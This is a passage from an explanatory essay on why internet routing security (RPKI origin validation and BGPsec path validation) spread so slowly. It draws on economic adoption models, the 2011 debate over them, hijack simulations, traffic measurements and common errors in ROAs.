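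RoVista, a system that Chung presented, works from outside. It looks for computers that number their outgoing packets in sequence. The researchers prompt such a computer to exchange packets with a server reachable only through an invalid route. They then check how far the numbering has advanced, which indicates whether the packets got through.

Researchers can also watch which routes networks pass on. RIPE NCC and Snijders deliberately announce invalid routes, alongside valid ones for comparison. Madory counts how many of the feeds that networks send to Route Views, a public archive of routing tables, contain each route. If a valid route appears in most feeds and an invalid one does not, networks along the way are probably filtering. Madory applied the same method to every invalid route in the archive that had reached at least ten feeds. The average number of feeds reached fell 24%, from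 82.5 at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024. The method can also show when an individual carrier starts filtering. On 1 April 2024, an invalid route stopped passing through the US carrier Zayo at 16:24 UTC.

None of this cleanly separates networks that check routes from networks that benefit from other networks' checks. A small network whose only provider drops invalid routes never receives them, so from outside it appears to check routes too. A network may also check the routes it receives on only some of its links. Zayo announced in 2022 that it was rejecting invalid routes from its peers, but it kept accepting them from customers for two more years. Madory adds that the data are noisy, because the set of invalid routes keeps changing and how far they spread depends heavily on which carriers they pass through.

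The estimates therefore vary. APNIC reported in early 2026 that 26.6% of its vantage points showed origin validation. Ipregistry cites research in which 12.3% of networks had full protection and 36.2% did no validation. Madory and Snijders estimated in 2022 that being invalid cut a route's reach by half to two-thirds. These findings are compatible because a few large carriers that filter can keep an invalid route from reaching thousands of networks that don't.

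### Three ways to count the years

The flaw in BGP was known by 1996, when Smith and Garcia-Luna-Aceves proposed encrypting its messages and signing part of their contents. A majority of IPv4 routes had ROAs only in May 2024, 28 years later. The delay was 27 years if measured from the first work on S-BGP, and 12 if measured from the RPKI standards of 2012.

"Decades" is accurate only when counting from when the flaw became known or from the first design. For the first 15 of the 27 years after work on S-BGP began, operators had no finished standard to adopt. Their reluctance to deploy one can directly explain only the remaining 12 years, though weak demand may also have slowed the earlier design work, as Huston suspects it did with soBGP.

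## Why did networks wait for each other?

From 2012 most networks could have signed their own routes and checked everyone else's. But a ROA protects its holder only at networks that check, and checking protects a network only on routes whose holders have signed. In *Are We There Yet?*, Gilad and colleagues called this a "circular dependency". In 2017, when 6.5% of prefixes had ROAs, they looked for networks that passed on a company's legitimate routes but not its invalid ones. Among the 100 largest internet providers they found nine. At least 78 did not check, and the method could not classify the other 13.

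The problem is older than RPKI, and *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes it in general terms. Each user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt a technology and gets a benefit bᵢ(A) that depends on A, the set of users who have adopted it. A user who can wait without penalty adopts only when bᵢ(A) exceeds cᵢ. If the first few adopters would lose money, nobody goes first, even when a whole group would profit from adopting together. The tipping point is the share of users who must have adopted for the benefit to exceed the cost. Fax machines got past this point because companies first bought them to connect their own offices. A network has no such private use for a ROA, since it gains nothing by checking its own routes.

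### A small illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a holder gains 10 from signing if every network checks, and a network gains 10 from checking if every holder has signed. The burden of signing is 2 and the burden of checking is 3. If each gain is proportional to the share of the other group that takes part, signing is worthwhile once more than 20% of networks check, and checking is worthwhile once more than 30% of holders have signed.

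If we apply the 2017 rate of checking among large providers, 9%, to all networks, signing is worth 0.9 and costs 2. At the 2017 signing rate of 6.5%, checking is worth 0.65 and costs 3. No network has a reason to start doing either, although each would gain 20 for a cost of 5 if they all did both.

Suppose a registry then makes signing easier, cutting its cost from 2 to 0.5. Signing is now worthwhile once 5% of networks check, and 9% already do, so every network signs. That makes checking worth 10, so every network checks. Signing is then worth 10 too, so networks would keep signing even if the cost returned to 2, and the registry's help can be temporary. Cutting the cost of checking by 1.5 instead would have changed nothing, because checking would still have cost 1.5 and been worth only 0.65.

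The example assumes that the 9% keep checking. Checking is worth only 0.65 to them, so they must have some other reason to do it. If they stopped before anyone else signed, cheaper signing would not help.

Adoption is all or nothing here only because the networks are identical. If the value of full protection varies evenly across networks from 0 to 10, the cheaper signing first attracts the 44% that value protection most. About a third of networks then find checking worthwhile, which raises signing to 85%, and adoption settles at about 93% signing and 68% checking. Real networks do differ in this way. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found that whether a network checks correlates with its type of business, consistent with how much hijacks would hurt that business.

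### Were RPKI's incentives sound?

In 2014 Goldberg listed "effective incentives" among RPKI's strengths. She expected address holders to sign first, to protect their own routes, and networks to start checking later, to protect the routes they selected. Each would act for its own benefit, whereas a prefix filter at PCCW would mainly have protected others. Goldberg saw a "chicken-and-egg problem" only in BGPsec, where a network can't validate a path unless every network on it has signed.

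Gilad and colleagues found the same problem in RPKI. Their account and Goldberg's agree on who benefits but not on how much. Goldberg's first phase is the weak point, because signing protects nothing while nobody checks. But she was right that the problem is much milder for RPKI than for BGPsec. If 10% of networks adopted BGPsec at random, all four networks on a typical short path would have it in only 1 of 10,000 cases. If 10% of holders signed ROAs, a network that checked could immediately reject false origins for a tenth of the routes it receives.

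Ozment and Schechter thought authentication was especially hard to introduce because an unsigned message may be either forged or genuine. The recipient needs a secure way to find out who has adopted signatures. RPKI also avoids this difficulty, because a ROA provides that information. Once YouTube has signed a ROA for its /22, a network that checks ROAs can reject a conflicting route to part of that block and still accept routes from networks that have never signed anything.

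A network that checked routes risked losing contact with address holders that had made mistakes in their ROAs. Gilad and colleagues surveyed more than 100 network practitioners, and over 30% gave this as a reason for not checking. It was the most common answer, ahead of insufficient value and lack of customer demand. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (2017) attributes slow adoption to a lack of economic incentives and notes that many invalid routes are configuration errors. Waiting for other networks was therefore only part of the explanation.

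### A model in which networks compete for traffic

In *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), Gill, Schapira and Goldberg had already proposed a way to break the deadlock over path validation without relying on anyone's concern for security. They assumed that internet providers care only about carrying more paid traffic, and so would adopt path validation if it let them take traffic from insecure providers. The proposal covered both S-BGP and soBGP because it did not depend on how either worked.

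It had three parts:

- A router that has adopted path validation first ranks routes by business relationship and length, as usual. If several routes tie, it prefers one on which every network is secure. A partly secure path gets no preference, because that could lead the router to choose a forged route over a genuine one.
- Networks without customers of their own, called stubs, use a simplified version. They sign their own announcements but do not check anyone else's, and their providers set this up for them. Stubs made up 85% of all networks.
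- Governments or industry groups persuade or pay a few networks to go first.

Gill and colleagues tested the plan on a map of about 36,000 networks from December 2010, including some 6,000 internet providers. Adoption proceeds in rounds. In each round, every provider compares the traffic it carries now with the traffic it would carry if it alone changed its decision. In the main version of the model, the utility uₙ of provider n is the total traffic it delivers through its paying customers. Each network i that sends traffic through n to such a destination adds its weight wᵢ, which is 1 for an ordinary network and much higher for five big content companies. A provider changes its decision if

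uₙ(after the change) > (1 + θ) × uₙ(now).

The threshold θ is the cost of adoption as a share of the profit from carrying customer traffic. At θ = 5%, a provider with a utility of 1,000 adopts only if it expects more than 1,050. The provider looks one round ahead and assumes no one else will change their decision.

In one case from the simulation, two providers, AS 8359 and AS 13789, offer Sprint equally good routes to the same stub. Sprint has adopted path validation and at first sends its traffic through AS 8359, which wins the ordinary tie-break. In the first round AS 13789 calculates that it can win this traffic by becoming secure and securing the stub, and does so. By the fourth round AS 8359 has lost 3% of its original utility to competitors and adopts too. Its utility jumps to more than 125% of the original level, but the gain has disappeared by about round 15, when most of its competitors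 are also secure. The map contains more than 6,500 such contests involving an early adopter.

In the main simulation, θ was 5% and ten networks adopted first: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai, Limelight, Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent. In the first round, another 548 providers adopted, along with their stubs. When the process stopped, 85% of all networks were secure, as were 65% of the paths between them. Only 8% of providers ended more than 5% above their starting utility, while those that never adopted lost 13% on average. Early on, providers adopted to take traffic from competitors, and later they adopted to win back traffic they had lost.

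The share of secure paths lags behind the share of adopters because both ends of a path have to be secure. If a share f of networks has adopted, roughly f² of paths can be secure. The simulations came out slightly lower. At 85% adoption, f² is 72%, while the simulated share was 65%. At 50% adoption, at most about a quarter of paths would be secure.

Secure routing needed little competition to spread. Only providers had to favour secure routes, and only to break ties, which arose in 23% of their choices, so security could influence as few as 3.5% of all routing decisions. About 20% of providers never adopted it, because they faced no competition for their customers' traffic.

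The higher the costs, the more it mattered which networks adopted first. With θ below 5%, almost any group of early adopters was enough. At 10% or more, the five best-connected carriers had much more influence than 200 networks chosen at random. At 50%, even starting with the 200 best-connected providers secured only 53% of networks, and 96% of those were stubs whose providers had set up the simplified version for them. The five content companies alone achieved about as much as having no early adopters. Gill and colleagues also proved that finding the best group, or even getting within a constant factor of it, is NP-hard, so no known method can do either efficiently for large networks.

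Adoption could also reverse. In a second version of the model, providers earn money on traffic that arrives from their customers. In this version, the Indian carrier AS 4755 gained by turning security off, because Akamai's traffic then reached it through a paying customer instead of its own provider. The total gain was only 0.5%, too little to clear a 5% threshold. But at least 10% of providers could have a reason to turn security off for at least one destination, and in some networks providers would keep turning it on and off forever.

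### The "voodoo economics" dispute

Randy Bush, who later wrote the guidance for operators on origin validation, attacked the paper on the NANOG mailing list in September 2011. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011), Bush called its view of provider economics so naive as to be misleading. Price competition among carriers meant that traffic between providers often cost more than it brought in. Bush wrote that in the rare cases where providers had tried to shift traffic, they had usually got rid of it instead of taking it from others. He thought that networks would adopt routing security to prevent theft and incidents like the YouTube hijack, and that the main obstacle was the power RPKI gave to the registries. In a follow-up message, Bush said he had reacted because he worried that a new working group on routing at the FCC, the US communications regulator, might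 turn research like this into rules for operators.

Goldberg and Schapira replied the same day (Goldberg, 2011). They called customer traffic one "economic lever" among several, and argued that concern for security or pressure from regulators could only add to it. Many providers billed by volume, so more traffic meant more revenue, and falling prices were themselves evidence of fierce competition for customers. They answered doubts about the simulations by pointing to the paper's own statement that the model could not predict what would happen in practice. *Modeling on quicksand, dealing with the scarcity of ground truth*, by Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, returns to this difficulty and discusses how little reliable data researchers have on networks' connections, policies and traffic.

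Bush had also claimed that some of the largest carriers preferred routes through peers to routes through customers, contrary to the model. Two operators disagreed. Patrick Gilmore (2011) had checked well over half of the carriers that buy no transit, looking at a small number of customers, and found that the carriers preferred the customer routes. Jim deleskie (2011), who had worked for more than one such carrier, said they did so "every time".

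That autumn Gill, Schapira and Goldberg surveyed operators about the disputed assumptions, reporting 97 responses in *A Survey of Interdomain Routing Policies*. Among transit providers, 87% preferred customer routes, so Bush's exceptions existed but were not typical. They also asked about a common form of volume pricing, in which the provider ignores the busiest 5% of measurements and charges for the highest level that remains. Of those who answered, 46 used it and 38 did not. The sample was skewed towards large, expert operators.

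These answers support Goldberg on revenue but do not settle Bush's point about profit. A provider that bills by volume earns more when it carries more traffic, but it can still lose money if the extra capacity costs more than the customer pays. The model has no separate term for that cost. It counts any increase in customer traffic as a gain and compares that gain with θ.

Others in the thread questioned why security should be special. Neil McRae (2011) thought one could make the same case for nearly any feature of a transit service. Schapira (2011) answered that path validation, unlike most other features, necessarily moves traffic, because it is pointless unless routers use the results to choose routes. This is a good reason to expect some effect on traffic, but it does not show that the effect would be large enough to pay for new equipment.

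Nick Feamster, a networking researcher, suggested that Google, rather than the big carriers, might have the power to drive adoption. He thought path validation would be more likely to spread if the most valuable destinations adopted it and required everyone connecting to them to do the same. The authors replied that they had tried giving content companies up to half of all traffic. Owen DeLong (2011) objected that value is not the same as volume, because an access provider gets many complaints when its users cannot reach Google and few when they cannot reach an obscure site. The reply also did not address the requirement Feamster proposed. Content companies in the model can favour secure routes when there is a tie, but they cannot refuse to deal with insecure networks, so their weak influence in the simulations is little evidence of what such a refusal would do.

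### What does BGPsec's failure say about the model?

The IETF published BGPsec six years after the paper by Gill and colleagues, and hardly any network uses it. This does not refute their model, because its conditions were never met. No group of large networks adopted BGPsec first, and the model had shown adoption without early adopters only when deployment cost nothing, a case the paper called unrealistic. Goldberg wrote in 2014 that traffic incentives "could" set off a cascade if several other conditions held.

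Still, the model explains much less about how to start adoption, the hardest part of the problem, than about how adoption might spread afterward. Google or Sprint would have had to pay for path validation before there were any secure paths to use, and the researchers left it to governments and industry groups to arrange that. In the model, a content company never adopts unless someone has chosen it as an early adopter.

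The tie-break rule was also uncertain. The 2011 survey found no consensus among operators on where they would rank secure paths among their other criteria. Without a common rule, a provider cannot easily forecast how much traffic it would win. Gill and colleagues suggested treating forecasting errors as changes in θ, so a cautious provider would behave as if adoption cost more. A plan that worked with almost any early adopters when θ was 5% might then fail unless the largest carriers adopted early.

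Competition over ties also can't explain why networks adopted RPKI, the part of routing security that did spread. All the genuine routes to a prefix normally end at the same AS, so origin validation gives them the same result, whichever carriers they pass through. A carrier therefore can't win a tie by checking origins or signing its own prefixes.

### Was it a market failure?

Geoff Huston has argued for years that ordinary commercial incentives will not secure routing. His 2019 column *Why is Securing BGP just so Damn Hard?* partly blamed the fact that "no one is in charge" and compared routing security with other technologies that offer common benefits but little advantage to early adopters. In APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022), Huston answered yes.

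Huston's first argument was that a network bears the full cost of secure routing whenever it adopts, but the benefit arrives when "the last operator adopts this technology, not the first", because BGPsec's signatures are lost at the first network that does not use them. Until every network adopted BGPsec, he thought, the benefits were marginal at best.

Networks also struggle to find anyone to pay for secure routing. Consumers do not choose an internet provider for its routing security, which most of them have never heard of. Online services have more to lose from hijacks, but they already protect themselves with TLS, which browsers use to encrypt traffic and verify a site's identity. They would need TLS even if routing were secure, because attackers can intercept traffic in other ways, so they have little reason to pay networks for more protection. Huston concluded that secure routing resembles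 a public good, which benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute.

Regulation is the usual remedy for such a problem, since it prevents some networks from benefiting while others pay. Huston opposed it, at least for the time being, because he considered the technology too immature to make compulsory. A national rule would also impose costs on a country's networks while leaving them exposed to false routes from abroad.

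Checking routes is a public good, which makes it harder to supply than in the earlier illustration, where each network has its own reason to check once enough holders have signed. A network whose provider drops invalid routes gets much of the protection without checking anything itself. If every holder had signed and providers already stopped 80% of the false routes, checking would be worth only 2 to a customer network in the illustration, less than its cost of 3. The more thoroughly providers check, the less reason their customers have to do so. That may not matter much if the large carriers check, but checking could stop well short of every network even with all routes signed.

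Huston's argument fits BGPsec better than RPKI. He wrote that during partial adoption a network that checks routes is "no better off", because it cannot tell a false route from an unsigned one. With RPKI, this is true only of routes to address holders who have no ROAs. He also doubted that origin validation alone counted as a security mechanism, since an attacker can forge the origin. The Virtualizor attack in 2026 supports his point about forgery, but the carriers that blocked the Telegram hijack that summer did not have to wait for every network to adopt RPKI.

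A market fails when something would be worth more to society than it costs but nobody has enough reason to provide it. If applications can protect themselves well enough without secure routing, as Huston suggests, then networks that declined to pay for it may have made a sensible choice, and slow adoption is not evidence of market failure. But TLS does not keep a service online when a hijack cuts it off, and it depends on certificates that attackers can obtain by hijacking, as they did with Softaculous. Huston himself had described such an attack in 2019. Secure routing therefore offers some protection that applications cannot provide for themselves, though nobody in this debate estimated its value to compare with the cost.

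Huston raised the question again in *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?* (2024), this time for routing and the domain name system together. Slides for the 125th meeting of the IETF still list secure routing among the internet's "non-successes". That is hard to dispute for path validation. For origins, the record since 2022 counts against Huston's claim that the market offered no natural incentive strong enough to drive deployment, unless pressure from outside the market drove all of it. According to APNIC's *Reflecting on the Routing Security panel at APRICOT 2025* (2025), a lack of customer awareness was still an obstacle, yet by then holders had signed ROAs for half of all routes.

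## How much protection did partial deployment give?

During partial deployment, the protection ROAs gave depended on where the networks that checked routes were located in the internet. A network that doesn't check routes can get protection from others that do, but it can also undo its neighbour's efforts.

### Shielding and collateral damage

Gilad and colleagues explain both effects with an example of four networks. AS 1 holds 1.1.0.0/16 and has signed a ROA for it. AS 2 is a provider linked to AS 1, to an attacker at AS 666, and to AS 3, which has no other connection. The attacker announces 1.1.1.0/24, a small piece of AS 1's block.

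Suppose only AS 2 checks routes. It discards the false route, so AS 3 never receives it, and AS 3's traffic still reaches AS 1 even though AS 3 does no checking itself.

Now suppose only AS 3 checks. AS 2 accepts both the /16 and /24 routes and passes them on. AS 3 discards the /24 and keeps the /16. When a user on AS 3 sends a packet to 1.1.1.5, AS 3 follows the valid route and hands the packet to AS 2. AS 2 then looks up the destination in its own table, finds the more specific /24, and sends the packet to the attacker. Gilad and colleagues call this collateral damage.

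If the attacker announces the whole /16 instead, AS 3 may lose contact with AS 1. A router passes on only one route to each prefix, so if AS 2 chooses the attacker's route, AS 3 receives only that one. AS 3 discards it and has nowhere to send the traffic. Its users then have an outage, which is usually better than sending their data to the attacker.

The diversion through the /24 is also hard to notice, because the false route never enters AS 3's table. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this stealthy hijacking in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*. They stress that checking does not cause the hijack. Without its check, AS 3 would have accepted the false route and sent its packets to the same attacker, but the route would have been in its table, where monitoring software could find it.

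### The 2017 simulations

In 2017 a network that checked routes was likely to be in AS 3's position, because few large providers checked them. Gilad and colleagues found nine that did among the 100 largest, and only one of those was in the top 20. They used data from 44 Route Views collectors. Because invalid routes could be missing for other reasons, they counted a provider as checking only if, on the path of an acceptable route, it was the only network that had never passed on an invalid route. This also had to happen for three different companies.

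*Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* warned that such inferences can misidentify networks, since public routing tables reveal little about a network's internal decisions. But its own experiments with deliberately invalid routes also found only a few networks that filtered consistently.

The survey by Gilad and colleagues also found little enforcement of origin validation. Over 84% of the practitioners who responded did not enforce it, fewer than 6% did, and just over 10% only gave invalid routes a lower preference, which does not protect against a hijack of a smaller block. Actual enforcement was probably even lower, because the researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists that attract security-minded operators.

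They then simulated hijacks of signed prefixes on a map of the internet from July 2016, averaging over a million random pairs of attacker and victim. The results depended heavily on which providers checked:

| Providers that check | Success of a hijack of a smaller block | Success of a hijack of the same block |
|---|---|---|
| All of the 100 largest | About 22% | Below 5% |
| 100 chosen at random from the 400 largest | About 90% | About 40% |

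The same number of providers check routes in both rows. In the second row, most large carriers still accept the false route and pass it to their customers, and no other route competes with it because it covers a smaller block of addresses.

On average, a network outside this core gained almost nothing from its own checking. At the level of enforcement measured among the largest providers, hijacks of smaller blocks would still have succeeded about 60% of the time even if every other network had checked. *ROV++*, which proposes an extension to origin validation, similarly found that ordinary origin validation prevented less than 5% of these hijacks when 5% of edge networks adopted it.

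Gilad and colleagues concluded that enforcement by the top providers was necessary and sufficient for substantial benefits. "Sufficient" is generous, since an attacker still succeeded 22% of the time. But the result gave anyone promoting RPKI a short list of companies to persuade.

### Why did path validation add so little?

With origin validation, a router can reject an invalid route. Path validation is weaker during partial deployment, because a router that rejected every unsigned path would lose contact with all the networks that had not adopted path validation. The router therefore has to keep accepting unsigned paths, and can use a signature only as a reason to prefer a route.

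*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) examined how much weight networks should give security when choosing routes. Networks usually compare routes by business relationship, then by length. They could rank security above both criteria, between them, or below both, as in the 2011 adoption model. In a survey of 100 network operators, 10% ranked security first, 20% second and 41% third, and the rest did not answer. Ranking security first can be expensive because a network may have to give up a route through a paying customer for one through a provider that charges.

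Lychev and colleagues assumed that every network already checked origins, so an attacker had to falsely claim a direct link to the victim over ordinary, unsigned BGP. Even networks that have adopted path validation can still accept this false route, which Lychev and colleagues call a protocol downgrade attack.

AS 21740, for example, is a web hosting company that buys transit from Level 3 and has a signed, direct path to it. It also exchanges traffic with the carrier Cogent free of charge. Cogent normally offers it no route to Level 3, because Cogent reaches Level 3 through a peer link and does not carry traffic between peers for free. If an attacker among Cogent's direct or indirect customers claims to be connected to Level 3, Cogent accepts the false route, because it prefers routes through customers, and passes it to AS 21740. The false route looks like any other from the unsigned part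 of the internet. AS 21740 must then choose between a signed one-step path through a provider it pays and an unsigned four-step path over a free link. If it ranks security second or third among its routing criteria, it takes the free link.

If AS 21740 had ranked security first, it would have kept the signed path. Lychev and colleagues proved that any AS that ranks security first keeps its signed path, provided the attacker is not already on that path.

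To measure the overall benefit, they counted the networks that still choose a true route during an attack. Let S be the set of networks that have adopted path validation and N the number of networks in total. If attacker m targets victim d, let h(m, d, S) be the number of other networks that still route to d. The measure is then

H(S) = the average of h(m, d, S) / (N − 2) over all pairs of m and d.

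On a map of 39,056 networks, H, the average share of networks that keep the legitimate route during an attack, was already at least 60% with nobody using path validation. Origin validation cannot detect the attack, but it gives some protection because it forces the attacker to announce a path one step longer than the victim's own. On average, more networks therefore choose the victim's route than the forged one.

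Finding the best set of adopters of a given size is NP-hard, so Lychev and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the protection any deployment could give. For each attack, they identified the networks that would choose the false route no matter which networks adopted path validation. The limit assumes that deployment protects all the others.

| Rank of security | Operators who chose it | Ceiling on H | Greatest possible gain over origin validation |
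|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| Second | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

Realistic deployments did worse. In one simulation, about half of all networks adopted path validation, including the 13 Tier 1 carriers, which buy no transit, and the 100 next-largest providers. With security first, H rose by about 24 points. A similar simulation covered only attacks on 17 content companies, all of which had also adopted path validation. The guaranteed gains were 26 points with security first, 9.4 with security second and only 4 with security third, the ranking operators liked best.

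Adoption could make some networks less safe. In another example, a Polish provider, AS 52142, chose a true path of three steps over a false one of five. Then its provider adopted path validation and switched to a longer, signed route. This lengthened the true path to six steps, so AS 52142, which had not adopted path validation, switched to the false one. This cannot happen when every adopter ranks security third, but then the gains are smallest. If networks rank security differently, a brief link failure can leave traffic stuck on an unintended route after the link recovers. Lychev and colleagues therefore advised all networks to use the same ranking.

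### Should the largest carriers have gone first?

Earlier research, including the 2011 model, had recommended starting path validation with the Tier 1 carriers. Lychev and colleagues instead advised starting with mid-sized providers, meaning large networks that still buy transit from other networks.

Tier 1 carriers are hard to protect because most other networks reach them through links they pay for, and those networks prefer a false route through a customer or peer, as AS 21740 did. When an attacker targets a Tier 1 carrier and security ranks third, about 80% of networks choose the false route regardless of which networks have adopted path validation. The carriers' customers have a similar problem, since most signed routes to them pass through a Tier 1. When all 13 Tier 1 carriers and their stubs, about a fifth of all networks, adopted path validation in the simulation, protection for these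 adopters rose by less than 0.2 points. Starting instead with the 13 largest mid-sized providers and their stubs, a slightly smaller group, raised adopters' protection by about 1 point.

Neither an improvement of one point nor one of 0.2 would persuade many companies to pay for new equipment. The 2011 model's recommendation was based on which early adopters would draw in other networks, while the 2013 study's was based on which would gain the most protection straight away. The carriers that best spread adoption might benefit least from it at first.

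This tension is much weaker for origin validation, because a large carrier that checks route origins can discard a false route before it reaches thousands of other networks.

### How far do invalid routes spread now?

That is roughly what happened. By 2022 all but a couple of the carriers that buy no transit were rejecting invalid routes. Madory reports that such a route could reach no more than half of the feeds in Route Views, and many reached far fewer. By May 2024 only one of these carriers still did not reject them. In July 2026 Kentik wrote that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the internet. In an earlier analysis, Kentik credited the big backbone carriers, which "end up shielding much of the internet" because of their size.

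In January 2024, a hacker logged into Orange España's registry account with a leaked password and altered its RPKI records, which made many of its genuine routes invalid. The reach of one route fell below 20%. The outage was possible only because so many networks were by then rejecting invalid routes.

Filtering also seems to have contained hijacks that few people noticed. In September 2024, after Brazil ordered a block on the social network X, some Brazilian providers hijacked X's addresses and leaked the false routes abroad. Madory (2025) found in *Routing Security Landscape* that the only hijacked routes visible in public data were to prefixes without ROAs. Other networks probably rejected the rest. The public data cannot prove this, because a route that a carrier drops immediately looks the same there as one that nobody leaked.

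Most protected networks do not check routes themselves. *RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues) distinguished them from those that do by publishing a test ROA that made the researchers' own route invalid and showing it to one cache at a time. Networks that check for themselves stop responding at different moments, as their routers fetch the new data, while networks that rely on a provider's checks stop together, as 94 networks connected through Comcast did. Of 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 were protected, and only 1,127 of these did their own checking. The other 1,815 were protected by other networks' checks, the favourable version of AS 3's position.

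### Where does the traffic go?

The spread of a hijacked route shows which networks have accepted it, but packets from networks that rejected it can still reach the hijacker. APNIC's *Where did my packet go?* (2022) warned that checking routes does not guarantee that traffic will avoid an invalid origin. Later researchers measured how often traffic reaches one despite the checks.

In *Progress Yet to Be Fulfilled*, Li, Li and Chung announced an invalid route to a /24 from a research network and tried to reach it from 3,036 networks with RIPE Atlas probes, small measurement devices that volunteers host. Probes in 902 networks could not reach it, so the researchers counted those networks as protected. When they then announced a valid route to the /23 that contained the /24, probes in 307 of the 902 networks (34%) could reach the invalid origin. Their packets followed the valid route until a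 network that didn't check routes diverted them. This second test is closer to a real hijack, because the victim is normally announcing a valid route too.

In a further test with invalid routes that other organisations had announced, 568 of the 902 networks (63%) sent traffic to at least one invalid origin. Because a single invalid origin was enough for a network to be counted, this does not mean that 63% of hijacks succeed.

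A network can sometimes avoid the problem. AS 3 received the invalid /24 before discarding it, so it had reason to suspect that AS 2 would send those packets to the attacker. *ImpROV* (Li, Li and Chung, 2025) proposes using this information to send traffic for the affected block through a safer neighbour. In the paper's tests, the method added less than 4% to processor load. It cannot help a network like AS 3, which has only one provider.

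The largest study so far, *TORCH* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers IPv6. Between April and July 2026, it traced about two million paths from 1,653 networks towards prefixes with invalid routes. Where no other route to the addresses existed, 25.1% of the traces headed for the invalid origin. Most of the others stopped early, apparently because filtering had left them without a route. Where acceptable routes also existed, 67.8% to 88.8% of traces followed them, depending on whether they covered the same address block as the invalid route, a larger one or both.

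Tian and colleagues saw traffic heading toward at least one invalid origin from 1,643 of the 1,653 networks. Even networks that APNIC rated as filtering more than 99% of invalid routes sent some traffic toward invalid origins. But the overall share of traces heading toward invalid origins fell from 17.9% in the first week of measurements to 14.0% in the last.

A single large carrier can account for much of the remaining damage. The Ecuadorian provider Telconet announced an invalid /48 inside a customer's valid /32. Filtering appeared to limit the spread of the /48, which public routing data showed in the paths of only 55 networks, compared with 259 for the /32. But for this prefix and two similar ones, more than half of the traces went to the invalid origin, and at most 12% went to the valid one. Many of the remaining traces started on the valid route and were diverted on the way. The main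 cause was the Italian carrier Telecom Italia Sparkle, which held both routes and, like AS 2, followed the more specific one.

These invalid routes are mostly mistakes, such as announcements of smaller address blocks than the holder's own ROA allows, so they may not behave like attacks. Tian and colleagues suspect that some operators deliberately accept harmless ones when there is no other way to reach the addresses. When no other route existed, an average of about 30% of networks sent traffic to invalid origins that had an innocent explanation, compared with 9.7% for invalid origins that had none. When an acceptable route existed, the average was about 4.5% for both kinds.

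Chen and colleagues looked for stealthy hijacks in routing data from early 2025. They found 1,393 possible cases in two months and had high confidence in 318, where the route's origin conflicted with three separate sets of records. They could not establish how many were deliberate. They also modelled every combination of sender, target and hijacker across 77,600 networks, using estimates of which networks check routes. In 14.1% of combinations, the hijacker could take the sender's traffic without the false route appearing in the sender's routing table.

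### Did the pessimistic simulations hold up?

Gilad and colleagues predicted that protection would be poor until the largest providers checked routes and much better afterwards, and the reach of invalid routes did shrink as those carriers began to filter. In their simulation, hijacks of a same-sized address block had a success rate below 5% if all of the top 100 providers enforced the check. The Telegram hijack's initial reach of 1.6% is in that range, though one incident is weak confirmation.

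Their pessimism about the value of signing applied to 2017 and is now out of date. They may also have overstated how complete enforcement had to be, since by 2022 invalid routes had lost at least half their reach even though a couple of the largest carriers still accepted them. The comparison is rough because Route Views' feeds are not a random sample of networks, whereas the simulation measured success across all networks.

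The simulated 22% for hijacks of smaller blocks is harder to test. The IPv6 study's average of about 4.5% is much lower, but it excludes traces with no clear destination and those that switched from a valid route to an invalid one, and the study's networks were not a random sample. Collateral damage does occur, as the simulations suggested, and it will probably last. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) predicts that checking will remain partial for another decade.

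Nobody has been able to test the forecast by Lychev and colleagues, because hardly any network uses path validation. They also estimate that origin validation already keeps at least 60% of networks on the true route, but this assumes that the attacker must forge a path to the same block the victim announces, and so must compete with a shorter true path. The Virtualizor attacker avoided this competition by forging a route to a smaller block, which Hetzner's loose ROA allowed.

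## What stopped organisations that saw the benefit?

Hetzner's loose ROA, which let the Virtualizor attacker through in 2026, was an old and common kind of mistake. To write a correct ROA, an organisation has to know which of its addresses are in use and which networks announce them, and many organisations had lost track of this. Others could not sign ROAs without help from a customer, a supplier or a lawyer. These obstacles would have slowed adoption even if networks had not been waiting for each other.

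### Errors in ROAs

Gilad and colleagues compared the ROAs published in July 2016 with the routes visible at the time. Just over 8% of the prefixes covered by ROAs were invalid. A few may have been real hijacks, but most were probably errors. Holders had entered the wrong AS number, set a maximum length shorter than the prefixes they announced, or forgotten that a customer was using part of the block. A network that started checking would immediately have dropped routes to thousands of legitimate prefixes. In 38% of cases, the same AS also announced a valid route to a larger block, so packets could still get through.

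An operator could reasonably fear losing legitimate routes more than a hijack. ROAs covered only 6.5% of prefixes, so checking could protect at most that share of routes, while about 0.5% of all routes (8% of 6.5%) would disappear on the first day. Hijacks are rare and usually short, but a missing route would stay missing until someone at another organisation corrected a record. The operator's customers would notice that the same site worked through a competitor. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (Schulmann and Zhao, 2025) adds that networks earn money from the traffic they carry, so dropping legitimate routes costs them revenue.

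About a third of covered prefixes had the opposite fault, a ROA that allowed too much. Administrators told Gilad and colleagues that a high maximum length left them free to announce smaller blocks later. Swisscom's ROA for 81.62.0.0/15 allowed blocks as small as a /24, though the company announced only the /15 and its two halves. An attacker could have taken all the traffic for 81.63.0.0/16 by forging Swisscom's AS number and announcing two /17s, even if every network checked routes against ROAs. In June 2017, a tenth of ROA entries were open to this attack. The share of prefixes is higher partly because one loose entry can cover many announced prefixes. The two faults are linked, since an operator worried about invalidating its own routes has a reason to set the limit too high.

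Many of the errors were easy to fix. Twenty organisations had caused half of the invalid prefixes. Gilad and colleagues built a service that emailed warnings to 552 contacts, but all but 168 of the messages bounced. A month later, operators had corrected over 42% of the faulty ROAs where a warning about an invalid route got through, compared with about 15% where it did not.

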